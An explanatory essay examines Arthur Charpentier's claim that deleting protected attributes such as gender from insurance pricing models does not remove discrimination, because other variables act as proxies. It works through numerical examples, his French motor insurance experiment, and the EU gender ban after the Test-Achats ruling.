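# Arthur Charpentier on proxy discrimination and why removing gender or race from insurance pricing does not make it fair

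## What does Charpentier claim, and what counts as discrimination in insurance?

Insurers charge people different prices for the same cover, based on how much they expect each person to cost. Many countries forbid them to use certain characteristics, such as race or gender, to set these prices. Arthur Charpentier is an actuary (a specialist in the mathematics of insurance) and professor at the Université du Québec à Montréal. He argues that deleting the forbidden characteristics from the data before calculating prices, the obvious way to comply, does not end discrimination, because the remaining variables carry much of the same information.

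In its most forceful form, Charpentier's claim is that deleting the sensitive variable does not make a model fair in most realistic cases and "is likely to amplify the discrimination". Charpentier wrote this in a report that the Institut Louis Bachelier, a French body for research in finance, published in July 2022. Barry and Charpentier (2022) repeat the line in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* to support their own argument. Charpentier also wrote the textbook *Insurance, Biases, Discrimination and Fairness* (2024) and led a research project on the subject from 2023 to 2026, described in the SCOR Foundation's *Fairness of predictive models*.

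In *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (December 2022), Charpentier called deleting the sensitive variable "a very bad idea", first because it is easy to find a substitute for it with enough data. Second, an insurer that leaves the variable out can no longer properly measure or correct the discrimination. The second reason holds even where the substitutes are poor. In an interview with Jennifer Baker, *Actuarial Ethics and the Future of the Profession* (2024), he warned more generally that insurers can "capture sensitive information through proxies" without ever observing that information directly.

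"Amplify" is the hardest part of this to support. Zliobaite's *Omitted variable bias* (2015) contains a nearly identical sentence, but its example is pay. Employers have already paid Black workers less because of their race. A regression that leaves race out attributes that penalty to low education, which is more common among the Black workers, and so recommends even lower pay for everyone with little schooling. More data does not fix this. But insurance claims are costs that arise from accidents or deaths, rather than decisions like an employer's choice of wage, so getting from "does not disappear" to "gets worse" takes separate evidence in insurance.

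### How an insurer arrives at a price

Insurance pools losses by collecting money from many people to cover the few who have accidents. Leaving out expenses and profit, the simplest premium is the group's expected loss. An insurer without competitors could charge everyone the same average, but Barry and Charpentier explain why insurers in a market do not.

Suppose that half of all drivers have a 5% chance each year of an accident costing €4,000, and the other half have a 15% chance. Their expected losses are €200 and €600, so a single price would be €400. One insurer learns to tell the two groups apart and offers the safer drivers cover at €250. When they switch, a rival that still charges €400 is left with the riskier drivers, loses €200 on each on average, and has to raise its price or start sorting customers too. Actuaries call the sorting "segmentation" and the loss of safer customers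 "anti-selection".

Barry and Charpentier describe where this leads with an imaginary variable, Θ, that captures a person's risk perfectly. If Y is the person's loss, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

The last term is the variation that comes from differences between people, and the term before it is the variation that comes from luck. A perfectly segmented tariff charges each customer E[Y | Θ], so customers bear the variation that comes from their differences and the insurer bears the rest. For the drivers above, the total variance is 1,440,000 (in squared euros). The difference between the safe half and the risky half accounts for only 40,000 of that, less than 3%, yet the risky half pays three times as much as the safe half.

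Nobody observes Θ, so insurers approximate it with things they can record, such as age, occupation, postcode and, where the law permits, gender. When Charpentier told Baker that "Actuaries are paid to discriminate", he meant that they separate people by risk, and are supposed to do so only by risk.

Economists call a premium "actuarially fair" when it equals the policyholder's expected losses. Charpentier said in the same interview that the term is about "efficiency and accuracy, not ethics". A higher premium seems reasonable for someone who chooses to take up extreme sports, but an accurate price may still look wrong for someone with a hearing disability, who did not choose the risk. Charpentier also says that actuaries' idea of fair classification is close to what economists call statistical discrimination, treating a person according to the average of their group because it is efficient.

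Courts have often started from the individual rather than the group. In the 1983 *Norris* case on American retirement benefits, the court accepted that women as a class live longer than men, but held that this did not justify paying an individual woman less each month. An actuary and a lawyer can therefore disagree about whether a table is fair even when both accept its numbers.

### Unequal prices and prices by proxy

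A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, that by law or social norms should not be used to set the price. Charpentier also calls these attributes "sensitive", and notes in *Fairness and discrimination, PhD Course, #7 Sensitive attributes and proxies* (2024) that which attributes count as sensitive varies with time and region. Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a model is fair if the protected attribute is not among its inputs. In Charpentier's formal version, the attribute may enter neither the risk score nor the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. Anyone can check whether a model follows the rule by reading the list of inputs, which is presumably part of the rule's appeal.

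A proxy variable is an allowed variable that is statistically associated with a protected attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) uses the example of shopping at a men's clothing store. If men cause more motor claims, an insurer that never asks about gender will find that the shop's customers cost more to insure. A woman who buys presents there would also pay more, even though shopping there has no effect on her driving.

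Under the definition in Prince and Schwarcz (2020), *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, a neutral-looking practice is proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the insurer at least partly for that reason. They imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. If the model included applicants' genetic predispositions, membership of the group would probably stop predicting claims, because it was a proxy for genetics. If the model included race instead, membership would predict claims as well as before, provided that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy. The insurer is therefore discriminating by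 proxy on genetics and probably not on race, even if most of the people paying more are African American.

Charpentier describes indirect discrimination more loosely, as using a variable "highly correlated" with the protected attribute in place of the attribute itself. Read literally, that could make the Facebook group a case of racial discrimination too. The difference matters to any insurer defending a variable, because almost everything about a person correlates with gender or race to some degree.

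The group gap is the difference in average premium or predicted risk between two protected groups, whatever its cause. If men drive more miles than women, an insurer that bases prices on mileage will charge men more on average. This group gap is not proxy discrimination if mileage would predict claims just as well after the insurer had taken gender into account.

Charpentier does not always distinguish a group gap from proxy discrimination. In a post on French motor insurance, which R-bloggers republished as *Discrimination by proxy (a real case study)* (2024), he reports "discrimination in our portfolio" because gender-blind models produce different average predictions for men and women. That difference is a group gap, and showing that a proxy produced it requires further analysis. The confusion is common enough that the French financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), separates disparity, bias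 and discrimination as three levels of analysis in its discussion paper on algorithmic fairness.

### Three objections to a rating variable

People have objected to insurers' categories for well over a century, and for different reasons. Barry and Charpentier sort the objections into three types of bias.

Some categories do not match the risk at all, because of error or prejudice. In the 1970s, training manuals for American underwriters (the staff who decide whom to insure) described women as unreliable and unable to make financial decisions, which helped to justify pricing insurance by sex.

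Other categories do predict claims without causing them. In American lawsuits of the 1980s, plaintiffs argued that women had cheaper motor claims because they drove less. On this view, mileage was the legitimate variable and gender was only a rough substitute for it.

The last type covers categories that predict claims and that people accept as causes, but that society still refuses to let insurers use in pricing. Genetic data in health insurance is the standard example.

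Which objection applies depends on what causes the losses, which people often dispute. American regulators held long hearings on why credit scores predict insurance losses. Both insurers and consumer representatives accepted the correlation, but they explained it differently. Insurers said that a good score reflected careful behaviour. Consumer representatives replied that the scores predicted who would file a claim after an accident, not who would have one, and that insurers were charging people for being poor.

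The use of race in American life insurance fits all three descriptions, depending on whose view one takes. In the late nineteenth century some insurers charged everyone the same premium but paid different benefits according to skin colour. In 1884 Massachusetts prohibited "any distinction or discrimination between white persons and colored persons" in life insurance premiums. Frederick Hoffman, with the support of the insurer Prudential, responded in 1896 with a book of statistics on the higher mortality of Black Americans. Hoffman argued that charging Black customers the same rate would be unfair to white customers, so the only way to obey the law was not to insure Black people.

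Barry and Charpentier fault Hoffman for comparing selected and partial populations, which would make the racial category simply wrong. They also note that he read the correlation as evidence of an innate racial cause, where others would have looked for social and environmental causes. A legislator could accept every figure in his book and still refuse to let insurers price by race. But the ban on doing so governed premiums, and insurers could respond by refusing cover, which in effect left Black Americans uninsurable.

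### From race to postcode

Later laws restricted the use of race more completely, and many financial firms turned to geography. They refused to serve predominantly Black districts, a practice known as redlining. Prince and Schwarcz treat it as the classic case of deliberate proxy discrimination, because its purpose was to exclude Black customers. Barry and Charpentier place it among categories that predict risk without causing it, which may be too generous. Prince and Schwarcz cite research finding that redlining did not accurately reflect the risk of the areas, in which case it was simply prejudice.

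As evidence that the problem persists, Barry and Charpentier cite a 2017 study, which they summarise as showing that motor liability premiums are 10% higher in minority postcodes across the United States. The study, ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, covers only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas, the states that supplied claims data by zip code. Its comparison is also more specific. It compares quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with a clean driving record, in minority and non-minority zip codes where insurers had paid out similar amounts per car. In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged on average over 10% more in the minority zip codes. In California, where the disparities appeared only in the riskiest areas, 8 of 21 did.

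The industry rejected the method. In Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017), the chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry-backed group, pointed out that the method compared one safe driver's premium with the losses of everybody in the area. If that driver's risk differs from the neighbours', the ratio of price to risk can look discriminatory even when the price is right. The insurance regulators of California and Illinois also disputed the findings, according to Insurance Journal's *ProPublica Report Alleges Auto Insurers Overcharge Minorities* (2017).

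ProPublica had rerun the analysis with all 44 of its driver profiles and got similar results. It had also found one company, Nationwide, whose own loss figures were public in California. Using those figures raised the disparity at a Nationwide subsidiary from 14% to 21%. These checks weaken the objection, though most insurers' own losses remained private. Even if ProPublica is right, it found a surcharge that average claims costs do not explain, which is closer to mispricing than to a proxy that accurately predicts risk.

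Michigan later banned insurers from using zip codes, sex, marital status, occupation, education, homeownership and credit scores in motor pricing. The Markup reported in *Michigan's fair and reasonable reforms allowed car insurers to charge more in black neighborhoods* (2024) that insurers could still charge more in Black neighbourhoods. The law still let them price by territory if they drew the boundaries another way. Heller, a critic of the law, told The Markup that campaigners had only ever used "zip code" as shorthand for pricing by territory.

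### Proxies that nobody chose

Firms that redlined knew they were using maps to discriminate. Prince and Schwarcz argue that with machine learning, an insurer can discriminate by proxy without anyone knowing it. The insurer tells the software to predict claims as accurately as possible, and the software searches the data for whatever correlates with them. If a forbidden trait helps to predict claims, anything that reveals the trait will help too.

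Their example is genetic testing. A model without applicants' test results or family history can pick up part of the same information from television viewing, spending habits and location data. If the insurer removes the most obvious proxy, the model just relies more on less obvious ones. The insurer may never find out that a variable is a proxy, because the variable predicts well and the insurer has no particular reason to ask why.

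In 2022, Barry and Charpentier wrote that insurers' pricing models had not yet changed much, so their account of machine learning was about what the new methods made possible. In *Melting contestation* (2023), they added that eliminating protected variables had been "very effective in traditional models" but had become much harder with big data. This is milder than calling deletion a very bad idea, and it suggests that the damage depends on how many variables an insurer holds and how flexibly its model combines them.

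The risk of proxy discrimination also depends on why the protected attribute predicts claims. Prince and Schwarcz expect unintended proxies mainly where the attribute carries information that no permitted variable captures more directly, as a genetic test result does. Where the attribute only stands in for something measurable, better data can reduce the problem. For example, if gender predicts motor claims only because men drive more, inferring gender adds little to a model's accuracy once the insurer records mileage accurately.

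## How can a model price by gender when it never sees gender?

An insurer that deletes gender from its data still charges each customer roughly what similar customers have cost on average in the past. That average depends on how many of those customers were men.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, show this by comparing two prices. The best-estimate premium is the expected loss given everything the insurer knows about a customer, gender included. The unaware premium is the expected loss given the allowed variables only. If x stands for a customer's profile, meaning all the allowed characteristics together, a standard rule of probability links the two:

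unaware premium for x = P(man | x) × expected loss of men with profile x + P(woman | x) × expected loss of women with profile x

The insurer never has to calculate these probabilities. Its past customers with profile x were a mixture of men and women, so their average claim already reflects the mixture. The allowed variables can act as proxies for gender only if the share of men differs between profiles and men and women with the same profile differ in expected losses.

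### Large cars and small cars

In an invented portfolio, half the drivers are men, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women drive large cars. Everyone else drives a small one. Each year 12% of the men and 8% of the women make a claim, whatever car they drive. All claims cost the same, so claim frequency can stand for the premium.

Since 80% of large-car drivers are men, a gender-blind model predicts 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.2% for a large car and 8.8% for a small one. The average prediction is then 10.72% for men and 9.28% for women. This 1.44-point gap is 36% of the 4-point gap when the insurer priced by gender.

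The averages don't show what happens to people whose cars are unusual for their gender. A woman with a large car goes from 8% to 11.2%, although the car has no effect on her risk. A man with a small car goes from 12% to 8.8%.

The surcharge for large cars also depends on who buys from this insurer. A competitor with equal numbers of men and women in each type of car would predict 10% for both types, even if its men and women had the same accident rates as the first insurer's. Lindholm and colleagues likewise note that allowed and protected variables can be positively correlated at one company and negatively correlated at another.

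Car size is purely a proxy here, but many real rating variables also affect the risk directly. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes a simulation in which gender is linked to smoking, and the premium calculated without gender still discriminates indirectly. Smoking harms people's health whatever their gender, so an insurer has a good reason to charge smokers more. But a surcharge calculated without gender can also include an adjustment for smokers' likely gender, and nobody can separate the two parts by looking at the premium.

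### Why more data makes it worse

Suppose the insurer in the car example collects more variables that work like car size. Each describes 80% of men and 20% of women, has no effect on claims, and is unrelated to the other variables among drivers of the same gender. The gender-blind model then recovers more and more of the original gap:

| Number of proxies | Men's average | Women's average | Share of the 4-point gap that survives |
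|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.72% | 9.28% | 36% |
| 2 | 11.06% | 8.94% | 53% |
| 3 | 11.32% | 8.68% | 66% |
| 5 | 11.62% | 8.38% | 81% |

With three proxies, a driver who has all three typically male characteristics has about a 98% chance of being a man, and the model predicts 11.94%, almost the full male rate. This is why Charpentier worries about large datasets. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026) write in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* that abundant data makes combinations of variables more likely to reveal protected traits.

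The table probably overstates how fast this happens, because real variables carry some of the same information. Once an insurer knows the size of a car, its engine power adds little information about the driver's gender.

However, a combination of variables can reveal gender even when each variable alone does not. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, give the example of a car's colour and model combined with the driver's occupation. Suppose that half of all sports-car drivers are men, and so are half of all teachers, but that three quarters of teachers with sports cars are men. A model that adds up a separate effect for each variable would miss this connection, while one that uses combinations could find it. Regression trees, which split customers by one variable and then another, are a popular method of this kind, and Trufin (2025)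 warns that they do not guarantee premiums free of indirect discrimination.

An insurer could delete the proxies as well as gender, but Charpentier points out that every deletion also removes information useful for predicting claims. In the car example, a model with neither gender nor car size would predict 10% for everyone, so the insurer would lose what car size indicates about gender. Deleting smoking from a life insurer's model would also discard information about a cause of early death. Insurers already often depend on imperfect variables. Grari and colleagues note that the distance someone will drive is very informative about risk but unknown when the contract is signed, whereas the driver's address and the car's power are easy to obtain.

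### Charpentier's French motor experiment

In February 2024 Charpentier tested this on a real French motor insurance portfolio, in the post that R-bloggers republished. He removed gender from the data, then used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to rank the remaining variables by how much they helped predict claims.

Next he fitted a series of logistic regressions, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a driver makes a claim. The first used none of the variables, the next used only the top-ranked one, and so on up to 15. Gender was never an input. Charpentier used it only afterwards, to average the predictions for men and women separately.

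With no variables, the model predicts the same claim frequency for everyone. With 15, the average prediction was almost 9% for men and 8.2% for women, which reproduced the difference in the actual claims. Yet when Charpentier tried to predict the drivers' gender from the same 15 variables, he concluded it was not possible.

These results seem to conflict, but a short calculation shows that they do not. Let p be the share of men in the portfolio and π(x) the probability that a driver with profile x is a man. Men's average premium is E[premium × π(x)] / p, because each profile counts in proportion to the men in it. Women's average is E[premium × (1 − π(x))] / (1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

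group gap = Cov(premium, π(x)) / (p(1 − p))

This holds for any premium based only on x, however the insurer calculated it. In the car example, the covariance is 0.36 and p(1 − p) is 0.25, so their ratio is 1.44, as before.

The gap therefore depends on whether the expensive profiles contain more men and on how much premiums vary. If premiums vary a lot, even a small difference in the share of men can produce a noticeable gap. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that half of all drivers have a profile with a claim frequency of 12.6% and the other half have one with 4.6%. Men make up 55% of the risky half and 45% of the safe half. Men's average claim frequency is then 9.0% and women's is 8.2%, close to the French figures. But guessing "man" for every risky driver and "woman" for every safe one would be right only 55% of the time.

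The variables must carry some information about gender, because if every profile contained the same share of men, the covariance and the gap would both be zero. So when Charpentier says that gender could not be predicted, he must mean it could not be predicted well.

This problem differs from the privacy cases people often have in mind, where someone tries to identify individuals. Charpentier describes someone who searched anonymised New York taxi data for drivers who were inactive at Muslim prayer times, and found four who might be devout Muslims. A pricing model can produce a gap between groups even if it can't predict any particular customer's gender well.

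The experiment also shows that the model does not have to be very flexible. The random forest only chose the order of the variables, and the predictions came from logistic regressions that allowed curved effects for three of them. A more advanced method would not remove the gap by itself. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023), which corrects a logistic regression, a boosting algorithm and a random forest for the driver's gender, quotes a warning from the computer scientists Kearns and Roth that no predictive model provides gender neutrality "for free".

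### Did the French model use proxies?

The formula for the gap doesn't show why some profiles are riskier. In the example with 55% and 45%, the risky drivers might be people who just got their licence. If new drivers of both genders have equally many accidents, the higher price is due to inexperience, not gender.

This plausibly explains much of the French gap. How long a driver had held a licence ranked first among the variables, age ranked third, and the bonus-malus coefficient, which rises after claims and falls after claim-free years, ranked seventh. All three could predict accidents for reasons other than gender.

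Charpentier's two results together point towards this explanation. If men claimed more often than women with the same profile, a gender-blind model would miss part of the difference, because it cannot distinguish the men from the women. In the car example it misses 64%. A model whose variables barely predict gender would miss nearly all of it. But the French model reproduced the observed gap, so men and women with the same 15 characteristics must have had similar claim rates on average, leaving little difference for a proxy to capture.

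This is not conclusive. Charpentier gives rounded averages without margins of error, so a small difference between similar men and women could remain. Men might also be riskier than women in some profiles and safer in others, and these differences could cancel out. A more direct test, which Charpentier did not do in the post, would be to add gender to the model with 15 variables and check whether the effects of the other variables change.

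Lindholm (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, notes that the legal concept of indirect discrimination can cover both the use of proxies and any pricing practice that disadvantages either sex. The French model seems to do fairly well on proxy use but badly on disadvantage, since men pay more on average.

Being able to predict the protected attribute does not prove proxy discrimination either. Lindholm and colleagues construct an admittedly unrealistic example with two allowed variables and a protected attribute measured on a continuous scale. The first variable determines the expected claim and has a correlation of only 0.1 with the protected attribute. The second has a correlation of 0.9 with the attribute but affects only how much claims vary around their average. An insurer could use the second variable to guess the attribute quite accurately, but knowing the attribute would not help it predict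 the expected claim. The unaware premium is therefore the same as the best-estimate premium, though it still differs slightly between people with high and low values of the attribute.

### Does deleting gender amplify discrimination?

Charpentier claimed in 2022 that deleting the protected attribute is likely to amplify discrimination in most realistic cases. If discrimination means the gap between groups, the claim fails in the first car example, where the gap falls from 4 points to 1.44. More proxies of the same kind would bring the gap closer to 4 points but never above that. The gap did not grow in the French experiment either, where it returned to about its observed size.

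Removing gender can widen the gap between men's and women's average premiums if gender and an allowed variable have opposite effects. In a modified version of the car example, large cars add 5 points to claim frequency, while men's claim frequency is 3 points lower than women's in the same type of car. As before, 80% of men and 20% of women drive large cars.

| | Men's claim frequency | Women's claim frequency | Unaware premium |
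|---|---|---|---|
| Large car | 12% | 15% | 12.6% |
| Small car | 7% | 10% | 9.4% |

With gender in the model, men and women both average 11%. Men's preference for large cars raises their average by 3 points relative to women's, and their lower risk in any given car reduces it by 3. Once the insurer deletes gender, men average 11.96% and women 10.04%, so men pay more even though they have fewer accidents in any given car.

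The new gap follows from the correlation between car size and gender, which is 0.6. The gender-blind model keeps the whole +3 that comes from the cars. It keeps only 36% of the −3 that comes from gender, because the share it keeps equals the square of the correlation. The resulting gap is 3 − 1.08 = 1.92.

The gap is zero only on average, which Charpentier calls weak demographic parity. Strong demographic parity requires premiums to have the same distribution in both groups. The model with gender fails that too, since most men pay 12% and most women pay 10%.

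When the effects add up like this, deleting gender widens the gap only if the difference that comes from the allowed variables runs against the effect of gender itself and is large enough. With a squared correlation of 0.36, that difference must be more than 68% of the size of the gender effect. If it is smaller, or if both effects run in the same direction, deletion narrows the gap.

Even in the example where the gap grows, proxy discrimination makes it smaller than it would otherwise be. The model partly treats a large car as a sign of a safer, male driver, which lowers the price of insuring large cars. Under the aware premium, which prevents cars from standing in for gender, the gap would be 3 points instead of 1.92.

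"Amplify" could instead refer to the effect of the proxy, as in Zliobaite's pay example, where leaving out race increases the penalty for low education. In that sense, deleting gender does make things worse in the first car example. When the model includes gender, insuring a large car costs no more than insuring a small one. When gender is deleted, it costs 2.4 points more, so women with large cars are worse off. But under the model that includes gender, every man pays 4 points more than every woman, which most people would also call discrimination.

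So the claim is true in some cases, but saying "most realistic cases" would require evidence that offsetting effects are common in real portfolios, which the French experiment does not provide. Just before repeating the 2022 line, Barry and Charpentier make the weaker claim that if men and women differ in risk, other variables will capture the difference, and average premiums for men and women will still differ after the insurer deletes gender.

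## What happened when the European Union banned gender from insurance prices?

Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the European Union have had to offer men and women the same prices on new contracts. The simplest way to comply is to delete gender from the pricing formula, which Charpentier warns against, so the ban is a real-world test of his argument.

### The rule and its exception

The ban began with Directive 2004/113/EC, which each EU member state had to write into its own law. Under Article 5(1), insurers' use of sex in their calculations "shall not result in differences in individuals' premiums and benefits" in contracts concluded after 21 December 2007.

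Article 5(2) let countries opt out and permit "proportionate differences" if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. They had to publish the data and keep them up to date. They could not opt out of the rule that the costs of pregnancy and maternity must not make women's premiums higher than men's.

Every member state used the exception for at least one type of insurance, and all of them let life insurers price by sex, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011). They differed on motor insurance, where France, Germany and Ireland allowed gender pricing but Belgium, Bulgaria and Latvia did not.

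In 2008 the Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of the exception for life insurance. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the European Court of Justice whether the exception itself was valid. Before the Court rules on such a case, an advocate general gives it a non-binding legal opinion. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Advocate General Kokott (2010) advised the Court to strike out the exception. She noted that the Commission had originally opposed price differences between men and women and could not plausibly explain why it now defended them.

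In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with her conclusion, but its official summary gives a narrower reason. The judges reasoned that the directive treats men and women as in comparable situations and aims to give them equal premiums and benefits. An exception with no end date worked against that aim, so the Court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. This reasoning did not depend on whether the insurers' statistics were right.

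### What a single price does in each kind of insurance

Women live longer than men on average, so they cost insurers less in life insurance, which pays out when someone dies, and more in annuities, which pay an income for as long as someone lives. Charging both sexes the same price therefore shifts money from women to men in life insurance and from men to women in annuities.

Suppose that 0.4% of men and 0.2% of women of a certain age die each year, and that men live for 20 years after retirement and women for 24. If equal numbers of men and women buy each product, and leaving out interest and expenses, the prices are:

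| | Men, priced separately | Women, priced separately | Single price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium for €100,000 of life insurance | €400 | €200 | €300 |
| Yearly annuity income from €120,000 of savings | €6,000 | €5,000 | €5,455 |

With a single price, women pay €100 a year more for life insurance and men pay €100 less. With the annuity, the average man gets back about €10,900 less than he paid in and the average woman about €10,900 more. The single price also depends on the share of buyers who are women. If three quarters of the annuity customers were women, everyone's income would fall to about €5,217.

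In motor insurance, the effect of gender on premiums depends on age. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, analysed about 37,700 liability policies that one German insurer had in 2011. Men aged 21 to 25 paid about €129 a year more than women with the same car, mileage and other characteristics. Women aged 41 to 45 paid about €8 more than similar men, and women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more. A single price should therefore lower premiums for young men and older women and raise them for young women and older men.

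### Gender as a stand-in for behaviour

Kokott compared sex with race, because nobody chooses either. She thought it plainly wrong for a health insurer to set premiums by skin colour, even if the risk of skin cancer varied with it. She also argued that how long people live depends heavily on their work, diet, drug use and sport, and that insurers used sex partly because it was easier to record. In her view, using sex as "a kind of substitute criterion" for these factors was incompatible with equal treatment.

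Barry and Charpentier quote two of these passages, the comparison with race and the list of habits, and attribute them to the judge in the 2011 decision. Both come from Kokott's opinion of September 2010. The Court's official summary of its reasoning mentions neither.

They conclude that the judge thought individual behaviour, rather than group statistics, determines risk, and seemed to encourage insurers to price by behaviour. This goes further than Kokott did. She called it "perfectly legitimate" to assess risk by group, and objected to grouping people by sex. Under her argument, insurers could still charge smokers more as a group.

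She objected to using sex as a proxy for behaviour, while Charpentier worries about other variables acting as proxies for sex.

The American plaintiffs of the 1980s had made an argument like Kokott's, attributing the difference in motor claims between men and women to mileage. The German data do not fit that explanation for young drivers. Women aged 21 to 25 drove slightly more than men of that age, about 11,100 kilometres a year against 10,700, yet the insurer charged the men more. Young men might still drive at riskier times or in riskier ways, and one German insurer's prices in 2011 cannot show what caused American claims thirty years earlier. Barry and Charpentier themselves object that causes are very hard to prove, so choosing the "true" variable is partly a social judgement.

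In the 1983 *Norris* ruling, the court held that "even a true generalization about class cannot justify class-based treatment", so its decision did not depend on finding the true cause. Barry and Charpentier take this to mean that no classification is legitimate, though the case was only about sex.

*Norris* concerned an employer's retirement plan, which the European rule does not cover. The European Commission explained that a separate directive covers workplace pensions and allows different benefits for men and women if actuarial data justify them. A woman in a workplace scheme might therefore get a different rate from a man, even though an insurer would have to offer her the same rate if she bought her own annuity.

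### Pricing from recorded driving

Telematics measures driving directly, using a device that records data such as speed and acceleration. Barry and Charpentier quote the reinsurer Munich Re, which said that the directive gave telematics "an added push" because insurers could no longer use gender. Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination* describes a British company that called its product "Drive Like a Girl" and offered it to both men and women.

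The British Treasury's 2019 review, *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies*, also reported large-scale growth in telematics after the ban. The ban may not have caused that growth, since insurers that can identify safer drivers have a reason to do so anyway. Barry and Charpentier themselves wrote in 2022 that few new insurance products had got beyond pilot experiments.

Telematics would not necessarily make men's and women's average premiums equal. Munich Re expected more of the better young drivers to be women. As with mileage, such a gap need not be proxy discrimination. Barry and Charpentier worry instead that individual pricing could make cover unaffordable for the riskiest drivers.

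### Which correlated variables stayed lawful

The directive also bans indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral-looking factor puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. An insurer can justify such a factor if it is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Commission wrote in its guidelines that factors correlated with gender remain lawful if they are "true risk factors in their own right". Motor insurers can charge more for a larger engine, even though men drive more powerful cars, but they cannot charge more because of the driver's height or weight.

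Other variables are harder to classify. In a presentation to Irish actuaries, Grennan (2012) contrasted a high-performance engine with the driver's occupation, and asked whether being a nurse justifies a lower premium or is just a proxy for being a woman.

A variable that passes the Commission's test can still partly act as a proxy, as smoking did in the earlier simulation. Aseervatham and colleagues simulated claims that depended on three variables, two of which were correlated. When they deleted one of those two, the estimated effect of the other rose from 4.04 to 5.24. Almost a quarter of the new estimate came from the deleted variable. If the deleted variable were gender and the remaining one engine size, the insurer would overcharge for large engines. They point out that the guidelines offer no quantitative method, so an insurer has no official way to calculate the right surcharge.

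The guidelines weaken one of Charpentier's objections to removing gender from pricing, that insurers can then no longer measure discrimination. European insurers may still record customers' gender and use it to set reserves, monitor their mix of customers and target advertising, as long as individual prices don't differ because of it.

### Equal averages or equal treatment

Barry and Charpentier see a dilemma in the ban. If insurers ignore gender, men and women still pay different prices on average. If insurers use gender to make the averages equal, a man and a woman who are otherwise identical will pay different prices.

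Suppose drivers of large cars have a 15% chance of a claim and drivers of small cars a 5% chance, whatever their gender. Half the drivers are men, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women drive large cars. If premiums again equal claim frequency, men pay 13% on average and women 7%. To equalise the averages, the insurer could take 3 points off every man's price and add 3 to every woman's. A woman with a large car would then pay 18% and a man with the same car 12%, although both have a 15% chance of a claim.

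An insurer that charged everyone 10% would achieve both equal averages and equal treatment, so Barry and Charpentier's claim that it will "never be possible" to have both is too strong. The insurer could also vary its prices by anything unrelated to gender. But it would have to stop charging more for large cars, and a competitor that priced by car size could then take its small-car customers.

The directive requires equal treatment rather than equal averages. Article 5(1) prohibits charging individuals different prices because of their sex, which appears to rule out using gender to equalise the averages, for example through a corrective premium.

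A defender of the ban can therefore reply that the law was meant to allow the remaining gap. The European Women's Lobby's *European Commission guides insurance industry on unisex premiums* explains that the ruling "does not mean that women will always pay the same car insurance premiums", and that prices will continue to reflect risk. In the example above, men pay more only because more of them drive large cars, and a woman with a large car pays the same as a man with one.

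Requiring the same distribution of premiums for both sexes would also have a drawback. Lindholm and co-authors note that if one group smokes more, such a rule could make it impossible to charge people according to their risk. *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, by Huang and Xin, describes a compromise called conditional demographic parity, which permits differences between groups that come from legitimate risk factors but restricts those that come from illegitimate proxies. The Commission's condition is similar in spirit.

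This reply rebuts Charpentier when he treats any difference in averages as discrimination, but it does not answer the complaint about proxies. A woman whose car has a large engine still pays too much, because her price reflects the risk of the men who usually drive such cars.

### Prices after December 2012

There is little evidence on how the ban affected prices. Before it took effect, the British government forecast that young women's motor premiums could rise by up to 25% and men's could fall by 10%. When HM Treasury reviewed the ban in 2019, it called data on the effects "scarce" in Britain and across the EU, and relied mainly on interviews with the industry. The interviews suggested that insurers were very unlikely to be using gender in individual prices. But insurers had also found new ways to assess risk since 2012, so the Treasury concluded that it could not judge from the final prices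 men and women paid whether the ban had worked.

The comparison site Confused.com put the average difference between British men's and women's motor premiums at £27 just after the ban, according to Ledger Insights. This fits Barry and Charpentier's prediction that removing gender from pricing still leaves a gap between the groups. The figure does not show how much of the gap came from proxies and how much from differences in cars, mileage and driving.

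Aseervatham and colleagues did separate the two, but with prices from before the ban. They removed gender from the German insurer's 2011 premiums in two ways. One was to delete it, as they expected most insurers to do. The other was to use a version of the aware premium, which includes gender when estimating the effects of the other variables and then averages it out. Any difference between the two results comes from other variables acting as proxies for gender.

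The two methods gave almost the same premiums for middle-aged drivers but noticeably different ones for the youngest and oldest drivers, most of all for young women. Deleting gender therefore seems to work well for most of this insurer's customers and less well for young drivers, for whom the original price difference was largest.

One likely reason is that the insurer's variables were only weakly related to gender. The strongest correlation was about 0.31, between gender and engine power among drivers aged 21 to 25. If a variable preserves a share of the gender effect equal to its squared correlation with gender, as in the earlier car examples, engine power alone would preserve only about 9%. But Aseervatham and colleagues warn that insurers could easily strengthen the proxies by combining age with other variables.

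The study estimates what would happen if an insurer removed gender from its pricing and changed nothing else. It cannot show what insurers did after 2012, when they could also add new variables or give more weight to existing ones.

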